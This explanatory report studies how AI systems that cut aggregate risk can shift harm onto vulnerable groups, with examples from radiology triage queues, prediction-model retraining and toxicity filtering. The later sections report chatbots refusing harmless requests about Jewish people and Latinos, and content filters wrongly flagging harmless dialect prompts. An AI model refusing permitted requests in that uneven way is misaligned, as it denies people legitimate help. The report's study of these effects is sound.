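# Detecting harm shifted onto vulnerable groups when AI lowers aggregate risk

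## How harm can rise for one group while the total falls

A harm shift occurs when an AI system lowers aggregate risk but raises at least one group's risk above its baseline, the risk that group would face without the system. Aggregate risk is the expected harm, in total or per person, across everyone the system affects. Harm shifts are a concern in hospitals where software decides which scans a radiologist reads first, in child protection offices that score reports of possible abuse, on roads with driverless cars, and among people who act on a chatbot's advice.

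Suppose a system affects a million people. For 900,000 of them, it cuts the yearly rate of some harm from 1.0 to 0.6 per 1,000. For the other 100,000, who already faced twice the risk, it raises the rate from 2.0 to 3.0. The larger group goes from 900 harms a year to 540 and the smaller from 200 to 300, so the total drops from 1,100 to 840, or about 24%. Someone who reports only the total will accurately describe a clear success but leave out the 100 additional harms a year in the higher-risk group.

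Before this concern was applied to AI, Whipple pointed out in *Redistributing Risk* that health and safety rules sometimes just move risk from some people to others. He added that nobody knew how often this happened, and that many such rules, perhaps most, work without conspicuously shifting risk. Writers on driverless cars have since taken up the idea. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which automation halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. This is arithmetically possible if pedestrians initially make up less than a quarter of deaths. For example, total deaths could fall from 1,000 to 500 while pedestrian deaths rose from 150 to 300.

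### Why the total hides a small group

Write *w* for a group's share of the population and *r* for its risk. Aggregate risk per person is the sum of *w* × *r* over all the groups. As long as the shares stay fixed, the change in aggregate risk (Δ stands for "change in") is

ΔR = w₁Δr₁ + w₂Δr₂ + …

with one term for each group. In the two-group example this gives 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × (+1.0) = −0.36 + 0.10 = −0.26 per 1,000, or 260 fewer harms in a million people. Per person, the smaller group's loss is two and a half times the larger group's gain. It enters the sum at a tenth of its size.

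The larger group's gain lowers the total rate by 0.36 per 1,000, so the smaller group's rate could rise by 3.6 per 1,000, from 2.0 to 5.6, before the total stopped falling. If the smaller group made up 1% of the population, its rate could rise by 39.6 per 1,000. In general, the limit on this rise equals the average gain among everyone else multiplied by (1 − w)/w, where w is the smaller group's share of the population. That fraction grows quickly as the group shrinks.

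Reporting results by group helps only if the categories separate the people who lost from those who gained. If a broader category combines the 100,000 people who lost with 300,000 of those who gained, its rate falls from 1.25 to 1.20 per 1,000, and a table by category shows every group improving. For a similar reason, *Incorporating concepts of inequality and inequity into health benefits analysis* (Levy, Chemerynski and Tuchmann, 2006) recommends that analysts of pollution rules use the finest geographic resolution their data allow. Even in a well-chosen group, average harm can fall while some members do worse. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the fraction negatively affected, which is the share of individuals whose outcome is worse with an intervention than it would have been without it.

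### Four patterns behind a falling figure

A drop from 1,100 harms to 840 can happen in different ways. The first three rows below all total 840 harms. In the last row, recorded harm falls but actual harm does not.

| Pattern | Larger group, per 1,000 | Smaller group, per 1,000 | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 1.0 → 0.74 | 2.0 → 1.74 | 1,100 → 840 |
| Unequal gains | 1.0 → 0.72 | 2.0 → 1.92 | 1,100 → 840 |
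| Harm shift | 1.0 → 0.60 | 2.0 → 3.00 | 1,100 → 840 |
| Change in who is counted | 1.0 → 1.0 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 1,100 → 940 (recorded) |

"Equal" here means that every person's risk falls by the same amount, 0.26 per 1,000. The ratio between the groups' risks still rises from 2.0 to about 2.4, so someone who measures the gap by ratios would not call these gains equal.

With unequal gains, the smaller group gets a reduction of 0.08 while the larger gets 0.28. Members of the smaller group may have a fair complaint about how the benefit was shared, particularly since they needed it more. But they are still safer than they would have been without the system, so switching it off would hurt them, whereas under a harm shift it would help them. That difference in remedy is the main reason to distinguish unequal gains from a harm shift. A widening gap between the groups isn't enough to tell which has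 occurred, because the gap widens in both cases.

In the last row, nobody's safety changes, but 80,000 members of the smaller group drop out of the records, perhaps because they stopped using the service or moved to a clinic that does not report. The records now show 940 harms among 920,000 people, and the recorded rate falls from 1.10 to 1.02 per 1,000 only because high-risk people make up a smaller share of those counted. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) analyses the same effect for the errors of prediction models. When only the mix of groups changes, the change in average risk depends on how far the shares move, how much the group risks differ, and whether the mix shifts toward or away from the riskier groups.

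To cover both kinds of change, the formula needs a second part:

ΔR = Σ (old share × change in risk) + Σ (change in share × new risk)

The first sum measures the change in people's risk, and the second measures the change in who is counted. The two can have opposite signs. If the rate for the 20,000 people who remain in the records also rises from 2.0 to 3.0, the first sum is +0.10 and the second is about −0.16. The recorded average still falls, to 1.04, even though one group's risk rose and no group's fell.

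### Vulnerable groups and non-users

The smaller group in the example starts with twice the risk, and real groups that lose from a shift may well start at higher risk too. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Cumulative Risk Assessment Planning and Problem Formulation* (2025) define vulnerability to include how much people encounter a hazard, how susceptible they are to it, and how well they can anticipate harm and recover from it. A person can be badly placed on one of these and not on the others. For example, a chatbot may sometimes get a drug dose wrong. Someone with no doctor to call will rely on it more often (exposure). Someone with failing kidneys has less room for error in the dose (susceptibility). Someone who lives alone, far from a hospital, may get help too late (recovery).

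Because these factors tend to multiply, a system can treat everyone identically and still add more harm to one group than another. Levy and colleagues give the example of a pollutant that raises everyone's chance of an emergency visit for asthma by 5%. Groups that already have more asthma visits account for a disproportionate share of the extra ones. In the two-group example, a uniform 5% increase would add 0.05 per 1,000 to the larger group's rate and 0.10 per 1,000 to the smaller group's.

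Harm can also shift onto people who never use the system. If the larger group is passengers and the smaller group is pedestrians, a company that studies only its own customers will find that harms fell from 900 to 540, a 40% improvement, with no group worse off. Its data will include none of the harm shifted onto pedestrians. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that decisions about a road user's exposure to risk should take account of vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. Pedestrians are vulnerable because they have no car body to protect them, and they have no say in the software, so their exposure is neither voluntary nor consented to.

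Records of past incidents suggest that harm to non-users is common, though estimates of how common vary. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people or organisations that had not interacted with the system. They also cite an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, in which the vast majority harmed the person directly using it. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the nature of generative AI. That is plausible, since the most frequent cause in their data was malicious use, largely deepfakes, which are designed to hurt someone other than the user. They also warn that the press may overreport sensational cases of this sort. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of one of the same databases, reports a more even split, with 39% of incidents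 harming members of the public going about ordinary life, 35% harming users and 34% harming vulnerable individuals (the categories overlap). These shares can't be converted into risks, because nobody knows how many people were exposed, but they make it hard to defend counting harm only among users.

Companies' own disclosures are a poor source of information about harm to groups. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risk statements that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. It counted how often a company failed to mention the type of risk both before the incident and in its next filing. This happened in 41% of cases where the incident harmed individuals or organisations, 53% where it harmed groups of people, and 78% where it harmed society. The filings exist to inform investors, so companies have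 no particular reason to include harms that cost them nothing.

### Choosing the baseline

Whether a group is worse off can depend on what its outcome is compared with. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm relative to a default action that the analyst has to specify. For a new drug, the natural default may be a placebo, and for a negligent medical decision it is standard clinical practice. For an AI system, there are usually at least three possible defaults: the older system it replaces, a human decision-maker, and the best alternative that someone could realistically have deployed.

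This version of the two-group example keeps the new system's outcomes at 0.6 per 1,000 for the larger group and 3.0 for the smaller, against a baseline of 1.0 and 2.0 under human staff. It also includes older software that served the smaller group worse than the staff did, and a retuned version of the new system that gives up some of the larger group's gain.

| Baseline | Larger group, per 1,000 | Smaller group, per 1,000 | Harms a year | Pattern |
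|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older software | 1.0 → 0.6 | 3.2 → 3.0 | 1,220 → 840 | Unequal gain |
| Human staff | 1.0 → 0.6 | 2.0 → 3.0 | 1,100 → 840 | Harm shift |
| Retuned version | 0.75 → 0.6 | 1.9 → 3.0 | 865 → 840 | Harm shift |

A vendor who compares the new system with the old software can truthfully say that both groups gained. Compared with the staff, however, the new system shifts harm. It also shifts harm compared with the retuned version, and the net benefit that was supposed to justify this falls from 260 harms prevented a year to 25. The right comparison depends on the question. If the organisation would otherwise have kept the old software, that is the right baseline for measuring what the new system changed. A regulator deciding what to permit has good reason to consider the retuned version as well. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) similarly includes among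 its criteria whether a system outperforms both the status quo and simple non-AI alternatives.

The baseline can determine which group appears to lose. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) constructs a case in which a clinical model selects patients for treatment. Over the whole population, the model does better than both treating everyone and treating no one. But it does worse than treating no one among men, and worse than treating everyone among women. An analyst who uses no treatment as the baseline will therefore see harm shift onto men while women gain, and one who uses universal treatment will see the reverse.

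Analysts sometimes have to estimate a baseline that never happened. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compares decisions by staff alone, by staff with an algorithm, and by the algorithm alone. The last arrangement was hypothetical. To estimate its results, the researchers assumed that children selected for follow-up by staff, but not by the algorithm, would have been no worse off without the follow-up. This assumption gives a best case for the algorithm. As the researchers acknowledge, it also guarantees that the algorithm does better than staff alone, so that comparison is not evidence that the algorithm is safer.

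When each new version is compared only with the previous one, a series of changes that each look acceptable can leave people worse off than at the start. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three hypothetical options for latent tuberculosis: no treatment, strong antibiotics and weak antibiotics. At least half of patients do better on the strong drugs than untreated, and at least half do better on the weak drugs than on the strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better untreated than on the weak drugs. This circle is possible because the comparisons count how many patients do better or worse but ignore by how much. Average risks cannot form such a circle, but they can rise gradually. If a developer tolerates a 5% rise in one group's risk with each update, always measured against the previous version, five updates can raise that group's risk by about 28%.

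### Where the methods come from

Most of the tools for detecting such shifts come from three older traditions. Disparity statistics compare risks between groups, and *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* applies them to how a regulation changes health gaps between social groups. Cumulative impact screening, which developed in environmental regulation, identifies people who already face a combination of chemical and social burdens. Equity-weighted risk metrics account for the distribution of harm when calculating the total, so a unit of harm can count for more when it affects someone already at high risk.

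## How prioritising some cases delays others

Radiologists commonly read scans in the order they arrive. AI triage software changes that order by checking each new scan for signs of an urgent condition, such as a blood clot in the lungs or bleeding in the brain, and flagging suspicious scans to be read first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 of these products, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). The software doesn't add radiologists, so moving a flagged patient up the queue delays other patients.

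Some products only show an alert without reordering the list, but they save much less time. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 38 studies in which software that reordered the list cut turnaround times by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for alerts.

### Working out the waits

Suppose one radiologist is busy 80% of the time. Scans arrive at random, and the software flags 20% of them. Reading times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few very long) with an average of 10 minutes, and the radiologist always finishes the current scan before starting another. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) uses the same basic queue, except that a flagged scan interrupts the one being read.

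With exponentially distributed reading times, the scan being read needs another 10 minutes on average, however long the radiologist has already spent on it. The radiologist is busy when 80% of new scans arrive, so new scans wait an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8 minutes for the radiologist to finish the scan already being read.

It must also wait for the scans ahead of it in the queue. By Little's law, the average number waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. Scans arrive at 0.08 per minute, so if the average wait is W minutes, there are 0.08W scans ahead, which take 0.8W minutes to read. Without triage:

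W = 8 + 0.8W, so W = 40 minutes.

With triage, a flagged scan waits only for the scan in hand and for other flagged scans, which arrive at a fifth of the rate. Its average wait, F, is

F = 8 + 0.16F, so F = 9.5 minutes.

An unflagged scan waits for the scan in hand (8 minutes), the flagged scans already in the queue (0.16F, or 1.5 minutes), the unflagged scans ahead of it (0.64U) and any flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it (0.16U). Its average wait, U, is

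U = 8 + 1.5 + 0.64U + 0.16U, so U = 47.6 minutes.

The overall average wait is still 0.2 × 9.5 + 0.8 × 47.6 = 40 minutes. Each time one scan overtakes another, the first gains about 10 minutes and the second loses about 10. For each flagged patient, who saves 30.5 minutes, four unflagged patients lose 7.6 minutes each.

Both the saving and the delay grow quickly as the radiologist gets busier:

| Radiologist busy | No triage (minutes) | Flagged (minutes) | Unflagged (minutes) |
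|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| 80% | 40 | 9.5 | 47.6 |
| 90% | 90 | 11.0 | 109.8 |

Thompson and colleagues found that triage software saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. It also delays unflagged patients the most in those departments.

Total harm can still fall, because a minute of waiting does more damage to some patients than to others. Suppose 10 of every 100 scans show the condition, and the software flags nine of them along with 11 false alarms. The average wait for people with the condition falls from 40 minutes to 13.3, and everyone else's rises from 40 minutes to 43.0. Total waiting time stays the same, because the 267 minutes saved by the first group are added to the waits of the second. If harm is proportional to waiting time, total harm falls whenever a minute's delay is worse for a patient with the condition than for the average patient without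 it. If it is ten times worse, total harm from waiting falls by about 32%.

### Who waits longer

Most of the people who wait longer have no urgent condition, and three extra minutes will rarely matter to them. But the software in the example misses one in ten patients with the urgent condition it is looking for, and they wait 47.6 minutes instead of 40. A table of average waits by diagnosis would not show this, because patients with the condition wait far less on average. The fraction negatively affected, introduced earlier, is meant to capture such losses.

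The longest waits can also grow while the average falls. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated about a million chest X-rays using arrival and reading patterns from a Hamburg hospital. AI triage cut the average time to a report for a collapsed lung from 80 minutes to 36, but the longest time rose from 890 minutes to 1,178 because the model missed 18% of collapsed lungs and sent them towards the back of the queue. For X-rays with no abnormal finding, the average rose from 80 minutes to 114.

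Making the model more sensitive, so that it missed only 5% of cases, did not shorten the longest wait for a collapsed lung, which was 1,293 minutes. A cap on waiting time, which sent overdue X-rays to the front of the queue, cut the longest wait to 979 minutes and raised the average only slightly, to 38.5 minutes. Each maximum is the single worst case in a very large simulation, so it shows how long a missed case can wait but not how many patients wait that long.

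Patients with an urgent condition that no model looks for are also at risk of delay. The software can flag their scans only by accident. If it doesn't process their type of scan, all of their scans wait behind the flagged ones.

Suppose the software catches 90% of cases in one group of patients and 60% in another, and still flags 20% of all scans. The average wait for people with the condition is then 13.3 minutes in the first group and 24.8 in the second. Both waits are well below the original 40 minutes, so the second group benefits less, but harm has not been shifted onto it.

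In this queue, a group's average wait rises only if the software flags its scans less often than it flags scans overall. Patients with the condition in the second group would therefore wait longer on average than without triage only if the software's sensitivity for that group fell below 20%. When groups also include healthy people, the software will flag fewer scans from a group in which the condition is rarer, so that group's average wait can rise even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

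The rule covers average waits, which may not reflect harm. If a treatment stops working after a certain time, the extra delay could harm the 40% of cases missed in the second group more than being seen sooner helps the other 60%.

### The FDA researchers' framework

Mastrianni and colleagues built a simulation called multi-QuCAD to study these effects when several conditions and several triage tools share one queue. The user enters the mix of scans and diseases, the reading times, how busy the radiologist is, and each tool's accuracy. The program then runs the same simulated patients through two queues, one in order of arrival and one with triage. Flagged scans can all get the same priority or be ranked by the urgency of the suspected condition, and they can either interrupt a reading or wait for it to end.

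The three main scenarios involve brain scans, one radiologist and up to three conditions. A large vessel occlusion is a blocked artery that causes a stroke. A subdural haemorrhage is bleeding beneath the brain's outer membrane, and a subarachnoid haemorrhage is bleeding into the space around the brain. The researchers used these inputs:

- **Scans:** 30% are CT angiograms, which use contrast dye to show blood vessels, and 70% are CT scans without contrast. The researchers assumed this split because they found no published figures.
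- **Conditions:** 12.5% of the angiograms show an occlusion. Of the scans without contrast, 21% show a subdural haemorrhage and 5.3% a subarachnoid haemorrhage.
- **Reading time:** 30 minutes on average for every scan.
- **Accuracy:** The occlusion tool catches 92.4% of occlusions and wrongly flags 8.6% of other angiograms. The subdural tool catches 93.6% of its cases and wrongly flags 6.6% of other scans without contrast. These are averages across 12 FDA-cleared products for each tool, although the second set detects brain bleeds in general.

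The researchers varied how busy the radiologist was and ran 1,000 trials of 10,000 patients for each setting. The table applies the formulas above to the researchers' inputs for a radiologist who is busy 80% of the time and finishes each scan before starting the next. Without triage, the average wait is 120 minutes for everyone.

| Scenario | Occlusion | Subdural | Subarachnoid |
|---|---|---|---|
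| Occlusion tool only | 87 minutes shorter | 6 minutes longer | Not included |
| Both tools | 82 minutes shorter | 83 minutes shorter | Not included |
| Both tools, three conditions | 82 minutes shorter | 83 minutes shorter | 20 minutes longer |

The simulation shows the same pattern. With one tool, occlusion patients save time and subdural patients lose some, though each occlusion patient always saves more than each subdural patient loses. Adding a subdural tool turns that loss into a large saving and delays occlusion patients only slightly. The third scenario adds subarachnoid patients, who have no tool and wait considerably longer. The researchers ranked subarachnoid haemorrhage as more urgent than subdural for the demonstration, so the queue now puts the less urgent condition first. The second scenario leaves these patients out, so on its own it would suggest that the two tools help everyone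 with an urgent condition.

Ranking the flagged scans by urgency leaves the delay for subarachnoid patients about the same, because most of their scans are still unflagged. It saves occlusion patients a little more time and subdural patients a little less. Letting flagged scans interrupt a reading makes both the savings and the delays about 25% larger when the radiologist is busy 80% of the time.

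A tool set to flag more scans catches more true cases, but it also puts more false alarms ahead of other patients. In the one-tool scenario, occlusion patients save the most time when the tool wrongly flags about 20% of other angiograms. At that rate, subdural patients wait less than about 15 minutes longer. At higher rates, occlusion patients save less time and the subdural delay grows to about 50 minutes. Even at the ordinary setting, the formulas imply that about 40% of the minutes saved on flagged scans are saved on false alarms.

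False alarms can also help patients whose condition no tool targets. As the subdural tool's false positive rate rises, it flags more subarachnoid scans by mistake, and eventually patients with subarachnoid bleeds wait less than they would without the tool. By the rule given earlier, this happens only when the tool wrongly flags about 45% of the other non-contrast scans, which would defeat much of its purpose. In a fourth scenario, with nine invented conditions and four tools, patients with one untargeted condition waited slightly less because two error-prone tools processed their scans.

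All these results are simulated. Mastrianni and colleagues checked them against queueing formulas, and most of the estimated time differences agreed to within about 10%. No hospital has yet provided the data to test a queue with several tools, but an earlier version for a single tool and disease has had a real-world test in Chicago.

### What hospitals have measured

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compares 11,252 chest scans from before and after a Chicago hospital introduced a tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. For patients who had a clot, the average time to a first report during working hours fell from 68.9 minutes to 46.7. Outside working hours, when scans arrived more slowly, it fell by only 2.8 minutes, which could easily be due to chance. A simulation had predicted savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes, both within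 the margin of error of the observed savings.

The study doesn't report turnaround times for patients without a clot, and it includes missed clots in the average without reporting them separately. During working hours, the 97.5th percentile of turnaround time for clot patients fell from 425 minutes to 199, so there is no sign there that missed cases waited far longer. One weakness is that the researchers had to discard about a third of the original records because the recorded scan time was later than the report.

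The delay to other patients in Chicago was probably tiny. The radiologists who read these scans also read many other kinds, and the study's inputs imply that the tool flagged only about one in 200 scans in their combined queue. This would delay each of the other scans by well under a minute on average. In the FDA researchers' two-tool scenarios, the tools flag about 23% of all scans. A hospital that adds one tool at a time could therefore find a negligible delay at first and a substantial one later, much as several systems can together place a serious burden on the same people.

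*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial, which covered 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors in England. On randomly assigned days, suspicious X-rays went to the front of the queue. Radiologists could see the software's findings on the other days too, so the trial tested only the reordering. Across all X-rays, the median time to a report fell from 47.0 hours to 34.1. But patients did not get a CT scan any sooner (53 days in both groups), and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis barely changed, at 44 days against 46. The trial therefore found no clear benefit for lung cancer that could offset delays to other patients.

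Woznitza and colleagues do not report separate times for flagged and unflagged X-rays, and a lower overall median does not show that both improved. If three patients wait 30, 40 and 50 hours, and reordering changes this to 10, 35 and 75, the median falls although the average stays at 40. The trial offers some reassurance, since the slowest quarter of reports took at least 93 hours with prioritisation and at least 99 without it. In 22 cancer cases, the software classed the X-ray as normal but the radiologist did not. The median time to diagnosis in these cases was 50 days, against 38 when both classed the X-ray as abnormal. That comparison combines prioritised and ordinary days, so it can't show whether a lower place in the queue caused any delay.

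*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), a study from Singapore, reports results for the cases at the back of the queue. Eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they read the same X-rays again with AI triage and a tool that helped draft the reports. No class of X-ray waited longer the second time. Median turnaround fell from 563 minutes to 19 for X-rays classed as "critical" and from 672 to 64 for those classed as normal.

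This is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers measured turnaround from the start of a reading session, not from the time of the scan. The drafting tool cut the median reading time from 2 minutes to about half a minute, but that seems too little to explain why average turnaround fell by more than 13 hours. If eight radiologists shared the work equally, each would read about 132 X-rays, and saving 1.5 minutes on each would shorten the work by a little over three hours. Some of the difference may come from comparing live hospital work with a saved set of X-rays. The researchers also give no separate figures for missed cases. The classes depend on what the software detects, so an urgent case that it missed would count as less urgent or normal.

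Older studies of head scans also focused on the patients who were moved up the queue. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* (2023) describes one study in which the median time to a report for flagged non-urgent scans fell from 512 minutes to 19. In another, the average time for flagged outpatient scans fell from 674 minutes to 70, with no clear change for emergency scans.

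### Faster reading and added capacity

Triage has to delay someone only if the amount of reading work and the number of radiologists stay the same. In the worked queue, cutting the average reading time from 10 minutes to 9.7 is enough to bring the unflagged wait back down to 40 minutes, because waits in a busy queue are very sensitive to reading time. If the software also helps radiologists read a little faster, as the drafting tool did in Singapore, flagged patients can have their scans read sooner without making anyone else wait longer.

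If reading instead takes 3% longer, the wait for unflagged cases rises to about 58 minutes and the overall average to 48. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes a study of head scans in which radiologists took a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer on scans that the software had wrongly flagged, and 1 minute 5 seconds longer on those where it had missed a bleed. The study concluded that this inefficiency might outweigh the benefit in departments with many scans and few true cases.

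Adding a radiologist helps much more. In the worked example, a second radiologist would cut the average wait from 40 minutes to about 2 without any triage. The software would then have few waiting cases to reorder, so it could cause little delay. Similarly, in the Chicago model, a fourth radiologist during working hours would have reduced the time saved by triage to nearly zero.

If a hospital introduces triage together with faster reading or extra staff, every group may wait less than before even though the reordering still delays unflagged patients. To measure that delay, the hospital would need a baseline with the same staff and reading tools but scans read in order of arrival.

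## How changing a model moves errors between groups

Retraining or replacing a prediction model can reduce errors overall while increasing them in one group. This can happen without anyone intending it, because models are usually trained to make their average error as small as possible.

### Training for the lowest average error

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, 900 from one group and 100 from another, and flags everyone above a cutoff as ill. Ill patients in the smaller group tend to have lower scores, so a high cutoff misses a larger share of them. For simplicity, suppose training can change only the cutoff.

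| Cutoff | Errors, larger group | Errors, smaller group | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 100 |
| Middle | 54 (6%) | 20 (20%) | 74 |
| High | 45 (5%) | 40 (40%) | 85 |

Training picks the middle cutoff because it gives the fewest errors. If the hospital's old model used the low cutoff, the new model makes 26 fewer errors overall but doubles the smaller group's error rate. As in the two-group example, the smaller group's extra errors have little effect on the average, but here the average also determines which model the hospital gets.

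Training a real model adjusts millions or billions of numbers in small steps, each meant to lower the average error on a batch of examples. If nine in ten examples come from the larger group, that group usually has the most influence on each step. A flexible model with enough data may be able to fit both groups, so neither has to lose accuracy. The conflict arises when the model is too simple to fit both, or has too few examples from the smaller group to learn its pattern.

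Groups whose data are easy to fit also have an advantage. Suppose the two groups have 500 patients each. In the first, ill and healthy patients have clearly different scores, and raising the cutoff from low to middle cuts errors from 50 to 10. In the second, the scores overlap so much that no cutoff works well, and the same change raises errors from 100 to 120. Training raises the cutoff because this removes 40 errors in the first group and adds only 20 in the second, even though the model already made more errors in the second group.

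### Toxicity filtering and dialect

Attempts to make language models less abusive are a well-studied example. Most methods rely on comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and those labels can be biased. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two sources of bias. Labellers who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. And because much abuse is aimed at minorities, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in comments that really are toxic.

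A classifier trained on these labels can lower its average error by treating the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity. Developers then use the classifier to filter a language model's training data or steer the model's output. Either way, the model becomes less likely to produce abuse, but also less likely to produce harmless text in that dialect or about those groups.

Xu and colleagues tested four methods of reducing toxic output from GPT-2 medium, a small language model. One gave the model extra training on non-toxic text, two steered its choice of words, and one generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to the model. One steering method, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English (the variety associated with white Americans) and by 4.3 on harmless tweets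 mentioning minorities.

The other steering method, GeDi, has an adjustable strength. Before steering, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high. The tweets in the two dialects were matched for meaning, so subject matter can't explain the gap.

Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with the original model's. All four methods made the output less toxic, but its quality was consistently lower for prompts in African American English. Crowdworkers judged GeDi's continuations more on topic than the original model's half as often for those prompts as for prompts in White-aligned English.

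Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar effects in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They scored its training documents with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, and trained new versions without the documents that scored above one of three thresholds. The strictest threshold kept 22% of the documents. With harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would be classed as toxic fell from 44% to 17%.

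Filtering also raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error closely related to perplexity. Loss rose for every group's text, but most for text by or about marginalised groups. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered model did not. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterwards.

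Human raters agreed that filtering had reduced toxicity, but they often disagreed with the classifier about what was still toxic. After strong filtering, most of the continuations that the classifier scored as very likely toxic were false alarms. Of the continuations from the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The raters also saw no clear difference between dialects:

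| Measure of toxicity | African American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | 0.72 → 0.22 | 0.59 → 0.14 |
| Human raters: average toxicity | 0.11 → 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.04 |

With only 100 continuations per cell and standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, the human figures can't rule out a small gap. Still, someone relying on the classifier would conclude that the filtered model remained more toxic with African American English prompts, and might filter harder. That could make the model worse at the dialect without making it less toxic.

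Whether this counts as a harm shift depends on which harms are included. If toxicity is the only harm, both dialect groups benefited. If handling someone's dialect badly is also a harm, speakers of African American English benefited from lower toxicity but were harmed by the model's worse handling of their dialect. Neither study measured the two harms on a common scale, so their results can't show whether those speakers were worse off overall.

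Loss can also fail to reflect this kind of damage. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter on a model's output accepts at least a share *ε* of the text, it raises the loss per word-piece by at most −ln(*ε*)/*n* on a passage of *n* word-pieces. For a filter that accepts 1% of text and a passage of 50 word-pieces, the increase is at most about 0.09. A filter could therefore block nearly everything about one group and barely change the loss.

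### Current filters and refusals

The conditions that produced these results still exist. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 open collections of training text and found that African American English made up less than 0.2% of documents in each. It also tested 16 automated filters that developers use to clean such collections, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. Bias can also enter later in training, through reward models, which predict the answers people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately for African American English.

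Current filters fail in different ways. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters for image generators on 4,616 prompts in standard American English and on versions of each in five other dialects. NSFW-T, an open-source filter, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. Random typos that altered the prompts by a similar amount barely changed the rate, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the result.

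OpenAI's moderation service almost never flagged harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught fewer of the harmful ones in African American English (26.9%) and Jamaican English (25.4%) than in standard English (30.0%). A third filter, LatentGuard, caught 37.3% of harmful prompts in standard English and 52.4% in African American English. Kim and colleagues call the higher rate over-flagging, but it could equally be called better protection because the prompts were harmful. An AI model wrote all the dialect versions, and native speakers might phrase them differently.

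*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services carried out in 2024, also found both kinds of error. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic. In the same dataset, where the hate speech is implied rather than stated, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75.4% of toxic ones. Most of the services often missed hate speech against disabled people.

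Chatbots can also be more likely to refuse harmless requests that mention particular groups. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts in one dataset, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to someone who said they were proud to be Jewish.

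A model can be safe without refusing many harmless prompts. Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with the rate of complying with harmful ones (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of toxic ones, while Llama-3-8B did worse on both, at 11.1% and 0.30%.

Refusals can also protect people, and that protection is uneven too. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) took 800 requests for demeaning content and changed only the targeted group. Across GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, refusals were more common when the target was Jewish, Muslim or Mexican people than when it was Taoists, Americans or French people. The better-protected groups are probably the ones that safety training focused on most. Disabled people may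 not be among them. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, the highest rate of harmful answers for any group was 9.0%, from the Indian model Airavata on prompts about mental disability.

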